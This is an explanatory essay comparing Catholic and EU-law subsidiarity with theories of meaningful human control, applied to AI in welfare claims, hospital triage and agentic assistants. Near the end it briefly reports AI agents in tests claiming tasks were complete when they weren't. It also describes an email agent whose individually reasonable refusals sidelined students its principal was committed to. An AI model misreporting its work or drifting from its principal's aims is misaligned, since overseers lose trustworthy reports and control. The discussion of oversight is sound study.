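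The lowest competent level often includes everyone a decision affects, but not always. A town that keeps flooding may be able to raise its own riverbank, which would make it the lowest competent level. But if the higher bank sends the water into the next town, the decision affects people who have no part in it. A reading of subsidiarity based on who is affected would include the second town, and probably a river authority for both.

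A third reading gives each group its own proper work, whatever its size or closeness to the problem. Hungarian Conservative's *Subsidiarity in Christian Social Teaching* describes a society of vertical levels and horizontal spheres that respect each other's autonomy and cooperate. Spheres such as the family, the church and business stand side by side, so none is lower than another. On this reading, a town council should not choose a family's religion, even though the council is small and local. A village should not try a murder case either, even if it has capable people and is closest to the crime, because criminal justice is the state's work.

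Each reading has support in the papal texts. Pius wrote of "lesser and subordinate organizations", which suggests size, and John Paul's remark about neighbours suggests closeness. But Pius also reserved to the state what belongs to it alone, John Paul objected to depriving a community of *its* functions, and the *Compendium* defends the functions that fall to intermediate groups. The idea of proper work explains these passages best, because it accounts for why the family is protected even from a nearby council and why the state may keep tasks that a smaller body might be able to perform.

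It is also the hardest reading to apply. An inspector can find out whether a town is able to run a school, but not whether education is properly the work of the town, the parents or the church, a question people have fought over for centuries. A workable compromise might be to decide first whose work something is, and to consider competence only when that person or group is struggling.

The choice of how to read subsidiarity affects who should decide as software improves. If decisions belong to the lowest *competent* level, someone has to keep checking who is competent, and the required standard may rise as machines get better. But if a decision is the proper work of parents or patients, it remains theirs even when a more accurate machine can give them better advice.

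### Can a secular reader accept it?

The US bishops' (USCCB) edition of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the Church's summary of its doctrine, bases the principle on how God governs. According to the catechism, God does not keep all power but entrusts each creature with the functions it can perform, and so shows great regard for human freedom. It says that those who govern human communities should follow this example.

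A reader who does not believe in God, or that God governs this way, has no reason to accept that model. Pius raises a similar problem when he refers to a "right order", because he assumes that society has a correct arrangement for rulers to respect. A secular critic may think that people built the arrangement and can rebuild it whenever another works better.

The reply is that the premises do not depend on the theology. Pius called the rule a principle of "social philosophy". Many people with no religion let a child tie her own shoelaces even though a parent would be quicker, and many would object if a competent stranger took over the running of their club. John Stuart Mill, who was not Catholic, argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should often do things for themselves even where officials would do them better, because they learn from it, and gave juries and local government as examples.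 The European Union has also written subsidiarity into its treaties without reference to God.

This reply works, but the secular version is weaker in two ways. First, Pius held that absorbing a smaller group's work was a grave wrong, while Mill's argument shows only that people lose something valuable, which a large enough gain elsewhere could make up for. A defender of efficiency can then ask how many extra errors the benefit of practice is worth. Second, the secular version protects groups less securely than individuals. If a family or club matters only because of what it does for its members, it loses its claim to protection when they would do better without it. Someone who holds that each group has its own proper work also has to explain where that work comes from, and the theology is hardest to replace here.

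### The principle applied to AI

In January 2025 two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence. Leo XIV followed it with the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, signed on 15 May 2026, 95 years to the day after *Quadragesimo Anno*. The Holy See released it ten days later, according to Catholic World Report's *Full Text of Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). A commentary also titled *Magnifica Humanitas* reports that the 2025 note invoked subsidiarity in the governance of AI and called for several levels of society to share regulatory decisions. It describes the encyclical as a large step up in authority, since an encyclical carries more weight in Catholic teaching than a note from Vatican departments.

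Dividing the regulation of AI among several bodies does not settle which decisions AI may make. A city, a hospital and a national regulator could each have a say over medical software and still agree to let it prescribe drugs on its own. That arrangement would satisfy subsidiarity as the note applies it, even though no doctor or patient would be choosing the drug.

In paragraph 71 of the encyclical, Leo places technology companies, not the state, at the highest level. Pius in 1931 and John Paul in 1991 had worried mainly about governments, but the *Compendium* had already counted monopolies among the threats to subsidiarity. It also said that the wealth of industrial nations now rests more on knowledge and technology than on natural resources. With one update, a company whose model drafts prescriptions in ten thousand clinics can change how all of them treat blood pressure, faster than most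 health ministries could.

If companies stand at the top, the ban on taking over applies to them readily. A supplier that sets the threshold for treatment in every clinic, and lets no clinic change it, has taken over a decision that clinics used to make. The duty to help is harder to apply to companies. The state owes help to its citizens because it exists to serve them, as the third premise requires. A company's customers are not its members, and it may owe them only what the contract promises. Holding companies to the full principle therefore requires an argument that power on this scale brings public duties. The alternative is to give the duty to help to the state, which could require suppliers to let clinics inspect, adjust and leave their systems. The state, which earlier popes wanted to restrain, would then protect smaller bodies against a larger private one.

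The duty to help can also count in favour of AI. Many decisions moved upwards because people lower down lacked expertise. A small town sends its planning disputes to a regional office because it can't afford a planning lawyer, and a patient leaves the choice of drug to a specialist because the evidence is hard to follow. Software that explains planning law or the evidence on drugs could make the town and the patient able to decide for themselves again. The higher body would then have no reason to stay involved and, on the *Compendium*'s reasoning about substitution, should hand the decision back.

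In paragraphs 102 and 103, Leo argues against fully automated decisions on jobs, credit and services by appealing to mercy and responsibility rather than subsidiarity. A loan officer can see that an applicant fell behind while nursing a dying parent and decide to overlook the missed payments. The applicant also knows who made the decision and can hold that person to account.

Arguments from mercy and from subsidiarity can lead to opposite conclusions about the same lender. Suppose a village credit union, owned by its members, votes to let its own software approve and refuse loans without human review. The decision has stayed at the lowest level, but a refused applicant has nobody to plead with. Now suppose a national bank moves lending decisions from its branches to a committee of experienced people at head office. The committee can show mercy and answer for its refusals, but it has taken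 over work that the branches were doing well. Someone who accepts both arguments would object to both lenders and want a person in the village to decide.

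## Subsidiarity in European Union law: which level achieves the objective better

The popes set no standard of adequacy and appointed no judge to apply one. The member states of the European Union made subsidiarity a rule that officials, parliaments and judges had to apply to laws when they wrote it into the 1992 Maastricht Treaty. Lawyers struggled with it from the start. Jacques Delors, then president of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, reportedly joked that he would give a prize for a definition, according to Miettinen and Tervo in *Subsidiarity, judicial review and national parliaments after Lisbon*.

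### Three conditions

The rule is now in Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union. Another treaty article, called the legal basis, must first give the Union power in the field. Article 5(3) then sets three conditions for using that power.

1. The power is not exclusive to the Union. Only the Union may set customs duties, for example, so subsidiarity does not apply to them. The internal market, the environment, consumer protection, transport and energy are all shared with the member states.
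2. The member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objective of the proposed action, whether through national, regional or local government.
3. The Union can achieve the objective better, because of the scale or effects of the action.

Pollution in a river that flows through three countries easily meets the second and third conditions, because the country upstream has little reason to pay for clean water downstream, while the surface of a town's playground meets neither condition.

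The second condition is about whether the lower level is good enough, and the third is about which level is better. Under Article 5(3) as written, the residents who cook for their housebound neighbours would keep the work, because they do it well enough even though the contractor would do it better. The article is therefore close to Pius XI's rule.

In her 2015 opinions on a tobacco law, Juliane Kokott explained in detail how to apply the conditions. She was an Advocate General, an adviser who proposes a ruling to the judges of the EU's Court of Justice. Panara describes her method in *Subsidiarity vs. Autonomy in the EU*. Under the second condition, she considered whether the states had the technical and financial means to act, whether national or local features were central to the issue, and whether the problem crossed borders. Under the third, she looked for the value that Union action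 would add, which grows with the number of people and the volume of trade affected. She strongly presumed that a law dealing with a cross-border problem would add such value. But she did not accept that a connection with the internal market was enough by itself, because subsidiarity would then have little effect on most economic law.

### How national parliaments can object

Protocol No 2 to the treaties requires each draft law to come with a detailed statement that allows others to judge whether the draft complies with subsidiarity. National parliaments then have eight weeks to send a "reasoned opinion" against the draft. Each country has two votes, one per chamber if its parliament has two, so the 27 countries have 54 votes in total.

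Objections worth a third of the national parliaments' votes, or 18, trigger a "yellow card". For drafts on police cooperation or criminal justice, a quarter is enough. The institution that proposed the draft must then review it, but may keep it if it gives reasons. Under the "orange card", if a majority objects to a draft under the ordinary legislative procedure and the Commission keeps it, either the Council, where national ministers sit, or the European Parliament can reject it for breach of subsidiarity. The Council needs 55% of its members to do so, and the Parliament a majority of votes cast.

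According to the European Parliament, national parliaments have reached the first threshold three times and the second never.

| Proposal | Date of yellow card | Who objected | The Commission's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monti II, on collective action such as strikes | May 2012 | 12 of 40 parliaments or chambers | Withdrew it |
| A European Public Prosecutor's Office | October 2013 | 14 chambers in 11 countries | Kept it |
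| New rules on workers posted to another country | May 2016 | 14 chambers in 11 countries | Kept it |

The Commission did not concede a breach in any of these cases, even when it withdrew Monti II. On posted workers, it replied that sending employees abroad is by definition transnational. That is true, but it doesn't mean the Union must set every rule about their pay.

National parliaments still use the procedure, and sent 34 reasoned opinions in 2022, up from 9 in 2020. At the end of 2024 a conference of their EU committees recommended a lower threshold. The Commission opposed the change and said it would require a new treaty, as reported in Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*. In November 2025 the European Parliament voted 337 to 245 for a resolution that reaffirmed the importance of subsidiarity, according to Agence Europe's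 *European Parliament wants national parliaments to be involved*, but the thresholds did not change.

### When the objective is harmonisation

Once the Union has adopted a law, a member state can ask the Court of Justice to annul it. The United Kingdom did so with a directive on working hours in the Working Time case (C-84/94), which the Court decided in 1996. The British government wanted the Community, as the Union's main part was then called, to prove that the directive was needed by showing that working hours raised cross-border problems national laws couldn't solve and that common rules would bring clear benefits.

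The Court did not require that proof. The Council had found it necessary to improve workers' health and safety and to harmonise conditions, that is, to replace different national rules with common ones. The judges held that this objective "necessarily presupposes Community-wide action". Advocate General Léger had called it illusory to expect the member states to harmonise their laws on their own. He was right, but the British government doubted whether the laws needed harmonising at all.

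The Court reasoned the same way in the Biotechnology case (C-377/98) in 2001, when the Netherlands challenged a directive on patents for biotechnological inventions. It found that the states could not harmonise their patent laws alone and that the differences affected trade, so the Community could achieve the objective better. In British American Tobacco (C-491/01), a year later, the objective was to remove trade barriers caused by differences between national tobacco laws. Advocate General Geelhoed had already concluded that the internal market required action, so he wrote that "no further significance attaches to the principle of subsidiarity".

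The argument common to these cases has four steps:

1. The objective is for every member state to have the same rule.
2. No member state can achieve this alone.
3. The Union can.
4. So the Union may act.

The second and third steps are true of any rule on any subject, so once the legislature makes harmonisation its objective, the proposal passes the test by definition. The argument applies to the colour of front doors as well as to working hours, because it doesn't depend on whether the national rules were doing any harm.

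### When one objective carries another

In later cases the Court looked more closely at the facts. Vodafone (C-58/08), decided in 2010, concerned Union caps on the price of using a mobile phone abroad. The caps covered both the wholesale charge, which the foreign network bills to the customer's own network, and the retail charge, which the customer pays.

Advocate General Poiares Maduro had a good argument for the wholesale cap, which was that the customer's national regulator has no power over the foreign network, and the foreign regulator has little incentive to protect another country's customers. This argument doesn't assume that uniform prices are the goal. The retail cap was harder to justify, because each regulator could cap what its own country's customers paid. Maduro argued that 27 regulators might take too long and might care more about domestic calls. He also insisted that having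 a power does not automatically justify using it.

The Court upheld both caps because wholesale and retail charges were interdependent. This reasoning has some merit, since without a retail cap, a network that paid less at wholesale could keep the saving.

In Estonia v Parliament (C-508/13), decided in 2015, the Court relied more on the interdependence of a directive's aims. The directive, on company accounts, aimed to make financial information comparable across the Union and to spare small firms excessive paperwork. Estonia argued that member states could achieve the second aim better. The Court answered that even if they could, different national standards for small firms might undermine the first aim, so the Union could best achieve the two together. It did not require a separate assessment of which level could better achieve the second aim. How much different standards would undermine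 comparability depends on facts, such as how often investors compare the accounts of small firms in different countries.

Philip Morris (C-547/14), decided in 2016, followed the same pattern. The tobacco directive in that case banned flavours such as menthol to improve the internal market while protecting health. The member states might have protected health better on their own, but the Court treated the two aims as inseparable.

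Under this reasoning, the Union may pursue an aim that the states could achieve themselves if it is tied to an aim that only the Union can achieve. Some aims do depend on each other, as they did with the two phone charges. But a legislature can attach a wish for uniformity to almost any local aim, and a court that doesn't examine the connection will assign both aims to the higher level.

### How much the Union has to explain

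The judges also interpreted the duty to give reasons loosely, so it did little to offset this leniency. In Germany v Parliament (C-233/94), a 1997 case about bank deposit guarantees, the Court held that a law need not mention subsidiarity as long as the legislature had considered it. In the Biotechnology case, the Court found compliance "necessarily implicit" in three introductory paragraphs about the effects of differing national laws. It also rejected Estonia's argument that the legislature should justify each provision separately.

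In Philip Morris, the Court accepted the Commission's proposal and its impact assessment, a study of a law's likely effects, as sufficient explanation. *The Rise of the Procedural Paradigm* (2017), an article on how the Court should review EU laws, criticizes the judges for giving this point only one sentence. Kokott had urged the legislature to explain itself more fully in future, but thought judges should annul a law only for a "manifest error of assessment". In practice, a state that challenges a law has to show that the legislature was plainly wrong. In the Working Time case, the United Kingdom had asked for the legislature to bear the burden of proof instead.

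### Efficiency or autonomy

Gareth Davies made the best-known criticism of subsidiarity in *Subsidiarity: The Wrong Idea, in the Wrong Place, at the Wrong Time* (2006). Miettinen and Tervo quote his argument that the Union's internal market powers are defined in terms of creating uniformity. Because member states clearly cannot create uniformity alone, he argues, "subsidiarity no longer applies" once the Union announces such an objective. He called the principle a mask, "presenting a centralizing polity in a decentralizing light".

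Whether a proposed law passes the subsidiarity test can depend on how its objective is described. Suppose the Union proposes that all shops close at eight in the evening. The law passes if the objective is a single closing time across Europe, because only the Union can achieve that. If the objective is for shop workers to get home at a reasonable hour, the same law probably fails, because each country can do that itself.

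Choosing the objective more carefully would answer only part of Davies's complaint. The test compares how well each level would achieve the Union's aim and leaves out what the member states lose, such as a country's habit of shopping late on summer evenings. Davies wanted the judges to consider whether a measure was important enough to justify its effect on those states.

Panara thinks critics are wrong to expect the principle to put autonomy first. He reads Article 5(3) as promoting efficient government and protecting the autonomy of lower levels only where this does not reduce efficiency. A clause that put autonomy first would leave a matter with the lower level even if the higher one would handle it better. Several countries have clauses closer to this for local government. Germany's constitution, for instance, gives local authorities the right to manage local affairs, provided they can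 do so effectively.

The record supports Panara's account of the Court. In a study whose references run to 2021, he counted 44 subsidiarity cases since 1993 and found no annulments. The European Parliament's summary, which covers events up to September 2025, reports none either. A challenge brought by the French National Assembly in August 2024 was still pending two years later.

Panara's reading fits the wording of Article 5(3) less well. The second condition requires that the states cannot "sufficiently" achieve the objective, which protects adequate work at the lower level. But in Swedish Match, a 2018 tobacco case, the judges skipped this condition, the one closest to Pius's rule, and considered only whether the Union would do better. Panara also finds the same preference for efficiency in Catholic teaching, because it lets a higher body step in where a lower one can't cope as efficiently.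 This is hard to reconcile with Pius's statement that it is an injustice to take away work that smaller groups can do.

Germany had argued for something closer to the Catholic version of subsidiarity in Bosman (C-415/93), a 1995 case about a footballer and his sport's transfer rules. It said that sports associations should run their own affairs and that public authorities should intervene only where strictly necessary. The Court answered that subsidiarity could not allow private associations to restrict individuals' treaty rights. The case shows why judges might hesitate to protect every smaller body, since the association that wanted autonomy was also restricting the footballer.

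Courts can still enforce subsidiarity. According to Panara, the same or very similar principles have led to the annulment of laws in Germany and Italy. In 2015, for example, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a federal childcare allowance. The constitution permitted federal legislation in that field only where it was necessary for equivalent living conditions or for legal or economic unity, and the judges found that the allowance was not necessary for either purpose. They examined whether the country needed a common rule, a question the Court of Justice has usually treated as a political choice.

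### Is the procedure worth having?

Defenders of the EU principle can reply that it is valuable because it makes the higher level justify acting. *The Rise of the Procedural Paradigm* develops this argument. Judges can check whether the legislature collected evidence and whether that evidence supports its reasons, even though they lack the expertise and democratic mandate to decide whether Europe needs common accounting rules. A legislature that expects this check will also have to do the research before it acts.

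Martin Shapiro, whose objection the article discusses, doubts that judges can stop there, because a judge who decides whether the reasons for a law are adequate may soon be deciding whether the law is good. The article replies that judges cross the line when they consider whether the legislature made the best choice. A judge could therefore demand evidence that differing accounts deter investors, but could not decide whether helping investors matters more than sparing small firms paperwork. The article admits that this line is thin, but judges can use it.

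Such review led the Court to annul a reform of cotton subsidies in Spain v Council (2006), because the legislature had not taken certain labour costs into account. The article bases its proposed test on this judgment, which concerned proportionality, a related principle under which a law may go no further than its aim requires. Miettinen and Tervo see slower progress on subsidiarity. Since Vodafone, the Court has treated impact assessments as relevant evidence, though this has not yet helped a challenger to win.

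Better evidence won't help, however, if the legislature only has to prove that harmonisation requires EU action. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta addressed this problem in June 2026, in the first subsidiarity case that a national parliament had brought under Protocol No 2. A minority in the French National Assembly had used the Protocol to challenge an EU asylum law that requires member states to support countries under migratory pressure. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026), she thinks harmonisation should be a possible tool for achieving another goal, never the goal itself. She also thinks the institutions should explain why each particular law needs EU action, in "tailor made" rather than formulaic terms.

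This would remove the circular reasoning in the Working Time case, because the Council would have had to identify a harm caused by differing working hours. But Ćapeta found the reasons for the asylum law sound and advised the Court to dismiss the French action. Courthouse News' *French bid to sink EU migration pact hits troubled waters* reports that she quoted the Commission's statement that states acting individually could not meet "the need for a common EU approach to a common problem". That phrase again makes a common approach part of the objective. Her stronger reason is that migration affects several countries at once and separate national responses will struggle to deal with it.

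According to Francesco Maiani, a law professor who praised the opinion, she compared the Union with countries acting alone, not with governments cooperating outside the EU. That makes it easier to show that the Union does better, since a group of governments could achieve some things that none of them could achieve separately. The judges do not have to follow her advice, and eucrim's *Case C-553/24* listed no judgment in August 2026.

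### Uniform decisions at scale

A ministry that wants software to decide disability claims could do the same by defining its objective as "uniform decisions at scale". Fifty caseworkers will sometimes disagree about the same file, while a single program with fixed settings can treat identical files identically across a million cases. The caseworkers can't sufficiently achieve this objective and the software can achieve it better, so the test always favours the software. The ministry never has to check whether any decision was correct, and software that refused every claim would also pass.

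Consistency matters to claimants, who can fairly object if a neighbour with the same condition gets money and they don't. The ministry can measure how often this happens, and may find that clearer guidance or a second reader for difficult files would fix most of it. If the ministry wants uniformity for its own sake, however, it needs a single decider.

The ministry could also combine two objectives, as in the accounting case. It might want each claimant to get a proper hearing, which caseworkers may do better, but then argue that fifty separate hearings would endanger uniformity. The software would get both jobs, even though the ministry had shown only that the software was better at ensuring uniformity.

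The result also depends on which human the AI system is compared with. A caseworker who can consult colleagues and use software that finds missing documents is a stronger comparison than one alone with a file. Article 5(3) does not require anyone to help the lower level before judging that it falls short, whereas Catholic teaching makes that help a duty. A test for AI that borrowed only the European wording would omit this duty.

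A more useful objective would be to pay every entitled claimant within a month, and to pay nobody who isn't entitled. Caseworkers might achieve this well enough, with or without help, or the software might do much better. The ministry would have to look at the claims to find out.

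## Meaningful human control: the system must answer to human reasons

Suppose the ministry does check the claims and finds that its software pays the right people more often than the caseworkers do. Before letting it decide, people who insist on meaningful human control would still want to know whether the software responds to the reasons for paying the benefit and whether anybody understands it well enough to answer for its decisions, because accurate software can fall short on either.

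### From weapons to a general theory

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In March 2013 a British defence minister promised parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, explains why this promised little. Somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so every weapon is under human control in some sense. In a 2011 note, the Ministry of Defence had called it a "small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors alone, and thought this could be legal.

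The group therefore demanded *meaningful* control over each attack. Its planners must have enough information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A human must start the attack by a positive act, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) later told members of parliament that control had to be more than pressing a button on a computer's instructions. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that the phrase was central to UN talks on autonomous weapons by 2014 but still has no generally accepted definition.

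The Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out an influential theory of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from the observation that a person can be "in the loop" and still control nothing that matters. The person may influence only a minor part of the process, have too little information, or be unable to respond properly.

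Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their idea of control from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger in trouble in the street and know there is good reason to help, but be unable to go out because the process that keeps them indoors doesn't respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted the two requirements to people who act through machines, and called them tracking and tracing.

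### Tracking and tracing in an emergency department

In an emergency department, a nurse enters each arriving patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure into software that sets the order in which doctors see patients. The hospital wants doctors to start with the patients who would be harmed most by waiting.

A system tracks a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different. The hospital could check this in three steps.

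1. Change a fact that matters. If a patient's blood pressure collapses, the patient should move up.
2. Change a fact that doesn't matter. The same patient in a better coat should keep the same place.
3. Change the hospital's reasons. If the doctors decide that anyone with a weakened immune system and a fever must go first, the ranking should follow.

No software will pass these checks every time, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people must set a threshold of reliability for each purpose. What the users know also matters. A fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high is useful to a crew that knows about the error, but it misleads a new crew that doesn't.

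Suppose the developers trained the software on old records to predict which patients would end up in intensive care. The sickest people in those records usually came by ambulance, so the software gives ambulance arrival great weight. It predicts well on average, but a man with a heart attack whose wife drove him in has to wait behind a less urgent patient who came by ambulance. He would have gone first if he had come by ambulance too, so the software fails the second check. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same fault in an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

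This version fails tracking but can still meet the tracing condition. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to see that others may rightly hold them accountable for it. Here the head of the department knows that she is accountable for the queue. She also has the documentation, which lists ambulance arrival as the input with the most weight, so she could have foreseen what would happen to the man.

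In another version, the software passes all three checks and the doctors agree with its rankings. Its engineers know they tested it only on adults, but they assume the hospital is responsible for how staff use it. The head of the department accepts that responsibility but has never seen the test results and couldn't interpret them. The tracing condition fails because nobody both understands the software's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. If the hospital begins to admit children, the engineers won't know and the head won't see a danger. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing must therefore ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as identify someone to blame afterwards.

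A hospital can satisfy both conditions and still do wrong. If its directors want private patients to go first, and software carries out this wish under a manager who understands it, the software is under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and give the example of a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. They consider control necessary for a good system but not sufficient.

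### Four properties to design for

These conditions are too abstract for engineers to build from directly. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) proposes four properties that are more practical and illustrates them with self-driving cars and hiring software. In the emergency department, these properties would look like this.

1. The system has an explicit domain of use, with moral as well as technical limits. The hospital specifies that the software ranks only adults and must ignore their ability to pay, and the software stays within those limits.
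2. People and software have compatible pictures of the task. If "urgent" means "likely to need intensive care" in the software but "likely to get worse within the hour" to the nurses, they will misread the ranking.
3. People have enough ability and authority for the responsibility they carry. A nurse who answers for the queue needs the power to reorder it, and the time and skill to know when she should.
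4. Explicit links connect what the software does to decisions by people who know they are responsible. If it ranks chest pain above head injuries, the records show who chose that and why.

The third property includes the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. A hospital breaks the first part if it blames a nurse for a ranking she had no power to change. It breaks the second part if it lets her overrule the software when she has not assessed a patient herself for years.

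The first property is hard to achieve because people disagree about moral limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore expect the boundaries to stay blurred. They want humans to decide when a system may cross them, but this leaves open which humans should decide.

### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human and relevant in the circumstances. These reasons may belong to the nurse, the designers, the hospital or the legislature, so software can be under human control even if it does not always follow its operator's reasons.

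Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves somebody to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A tired nurse may want to see the noisiest patients first to quiet the room, which is a motivating reason. If a silent patient is bleeding internally, that is a normative reason to see him first, even if nobody has noticed. Veluwenkamp argues that a system must track normative reasons, because the theory of control behind the framework depends on them. A drug addict who acts on her desires still lacks control, because she can't act on the good reasons she has to stop.

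This seems right for the emergency department, but it is less attractive in a case from Kozlovski (2025), *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. A gambler tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The good reasons are against the trip, but Kozlovski doubts that the car should refuse. Someone can think the trip is a terrible idea and still think the passenger has the right to choose the destination.

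There is a further difficulty, because a good reason may belong to nobody in particular. If utilitarians are right, the fact that treatment would relieve suffering is a reason for the nurse, the engineer and the health minister alike. Knowing that the software tracks this reason then doesn't show which of them controls it. Veluwenkamp sees three ways out:

- Deny that all reasons are shared in this way, which rules out some widely held moral theories.
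- Go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, and give up the support of the theory of responsibility.
- Let tracing alone determine who is responsible, and use tracking only to check that the system responds to good reasons and relevant facts.

Veluwenkamp prefers the last. It is the tidiest, but it changes what tracking means. Software could then meet the tracking condition by responding to good reasons that nobody at the hospital had considered, and only tracing would connect the software to a particular person.

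Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that many reasons come with a role. A head of department has duties to everyone in the waiting room because she runs it, even if everybody shares the value behind those duties. Software that tracks the duties of her role therefore tracks *her* reasons. The reply works where one person has a clear role, and Baum and colleagues limit their claim to such cases. But a hospital contains many roles. A nurse may want to keep a frightened patient under observation while a manager has a duty to meet the ministry's waiting-time target, and the theory doesn't determine whose role should prevail.

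### When the reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski is mainly concerned with choices that the reasons leave open. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they aren't equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, and for most people it wouldn't.

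Hospitals face such choices when two patients need the same organ. One may be younger, and the other may have more children who depend on them. Software that must rank them will put one first, even if the balance of reasons favours neither. The ranking then can't track the reasons, because they don't settle which patient should come first. Tracing is harder too, because the doctor has to answer for the choice. "She is younger" is a reason to choose the first patient, but it doesn't explain why her age outweighed the other patient's children. Giving every consideration an exact weight would produce an answer, but Kozlovski thinks such weights may correspond to nothing real, and he finds it absurd to calculate the ideal response to a mutiny this way.

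He outlines three responses, though researchers have not yet worked them out for meaningful human control. Designers could make a vague standard more precise, for example by defining benefit as expected years of life, though other definitions would be just as legitimate. A person could commit to one of the options and so create a new reason for it, as the philosopher Ruth Chang proposes. Finally, the software could abstain and pass the case to a human, which would make it much less useful if such cases are common.

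Chang's idea suits people better than software, since she thinks that people shape their own lives through these commitments. A hospital could still commit in advance, for instance by announcing that it will favour whoever has waited longest, and the software could then track that policy. But if the reasons allow several policies, it matters a great deal whether the surgeon, the hospital or the country chooses among them.

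### Agents that plan their own steps

The triage software produces one ranking at a time, which a nurse can look at, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps an hour towards a goal. Baum and colleagues describe the leader of a research group whose agent handles her correspondence. If she approves every message, she loses the time she hoped to save, but if she only reviews periodic summaries, she may learn of a problem after it has done harm.

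In their example, the agent has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. Over a week, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would never have agreed to that, but she couldn't see the pattern from any single refusal. The agent tracked the reasons close to each action but missed a more distant one, her commitment to her students.

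Baum and colleagues conclude that she must do much of her supervising before the agent acts. She writes an agenda that sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must stop and ask her. Later she reads the record of its many actions and revises the agenda. After the week of refusals, she might add that students take priority over journalists.

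She also has to answer for harm that she could not have foreseen, even if her agenda was sound, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. Answering means explaining and justifying what happened, and she is to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse it. If the software fails to follow a reasonable agenda, its provider must answer.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the agenda and the reviews could become paperwork that gives an illusion of control. They require that the agenda express reasons as well as rules, that a human be able to compare the records with it, and that revisions change the agent's behaviour. These requirements make empty supervision easier to detect, but they don't prevent it. The leader also can't rely on the agent's own account, since agents in one set of tests reported tasks as complete when they weren't. If developers can't meet the requirements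 for a high-risk use, Baum and colleagues would postpone that use.

Their account covers a single person who supervises one or more agents. It leaves out cases where the principal is an institution, such as a benefits ministry or a hospital. In such an institution, one office may write the agenda, another may read the records and a third may answer to the public. The theory would have to explain how these offices share responsibility.

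### Control of a decision and control of a system

Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. As the phrase spread, people often dropped "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that the shortened phrase could mean control over a whole weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack.

The same ambiguity arises in the emergency department. The hospital controls each decision if a nurse must confirm each patient's place before it takes effect, and it controls the system if the head of the department can change the software's priorities or switch it off. The nurse might rescue the man with the heart attack this morning, but she is much less likely to notice that the software ranks people who speak little English slightly too low, because that pattern shows only in months of records. The head can find and correct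 it, but only after it has harmed some patients.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory allows for both kinds of control, since it doesn't require a controller to be close to the action in time or place. Some older weapons depend on a mixture of the two. For example, some ships carry anti-missile systems that fire automatically. Defenders of these systems argue that operators control them by understanding the sensors and limiting where and for how long the systems run.

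Recent proposals from companies and governments mostly concern control of the system. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic tells its Claude models to generally put safety first when their aims conflict, meaning that they should not undermine appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This priority protects people's ability to correct a model, but a model could comply and still make thousands of small decisions that nobody approves.

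Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal reported in September 2026, requires them to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement applies to each action, but it limits what the model may do and does not give a human the decision.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His proposed agreement covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Disclosure and checks are ways to govern a system, but "human oversight" could mean either kind of control.

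The same month, the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), the statement calls for "meaningful human oversight" and for stronger safeguards where a use of AI is high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. Reversibility is a sensible guide to the kind of control a decision needs. Correcting the system later may be enough if someone can undo the mistake, but when a patient could die in the queue, somebody needs to step in beforehand.

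DG Humana, an educational institute, asks whose agency the advisers want to protect. It imagines a housing clerk who has forty minutes to check a ranked list of two hundred applicants, or twelve seconds each. She may move any name, but she can't see what the ranking left out. More time would improve her control over the list, but the applicants would still have no say.

### How human control differs from subsidiarity

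Meaningful human control concerns what relationship a person must have to a decision, while subsidiarity concerns which person or body should make it. An arrangement can therefore satisfy either principle and fail the other.

Suppose a company in a distant city runs a town's traffic lights with an AI system. The manager in charge understands the system, answers every complaint and corrects mistakes within a day. The company surveys the residents, finds that most want buses to have priority, and sets the lights accordingly. This arrangement passes the test of human control, because the system tracks good reasons and its actions trace back to someone who can answer for them. But it fails the test of subsidiarity, because the company decides whether buses or cars go first, a choice the town council is capable of making.

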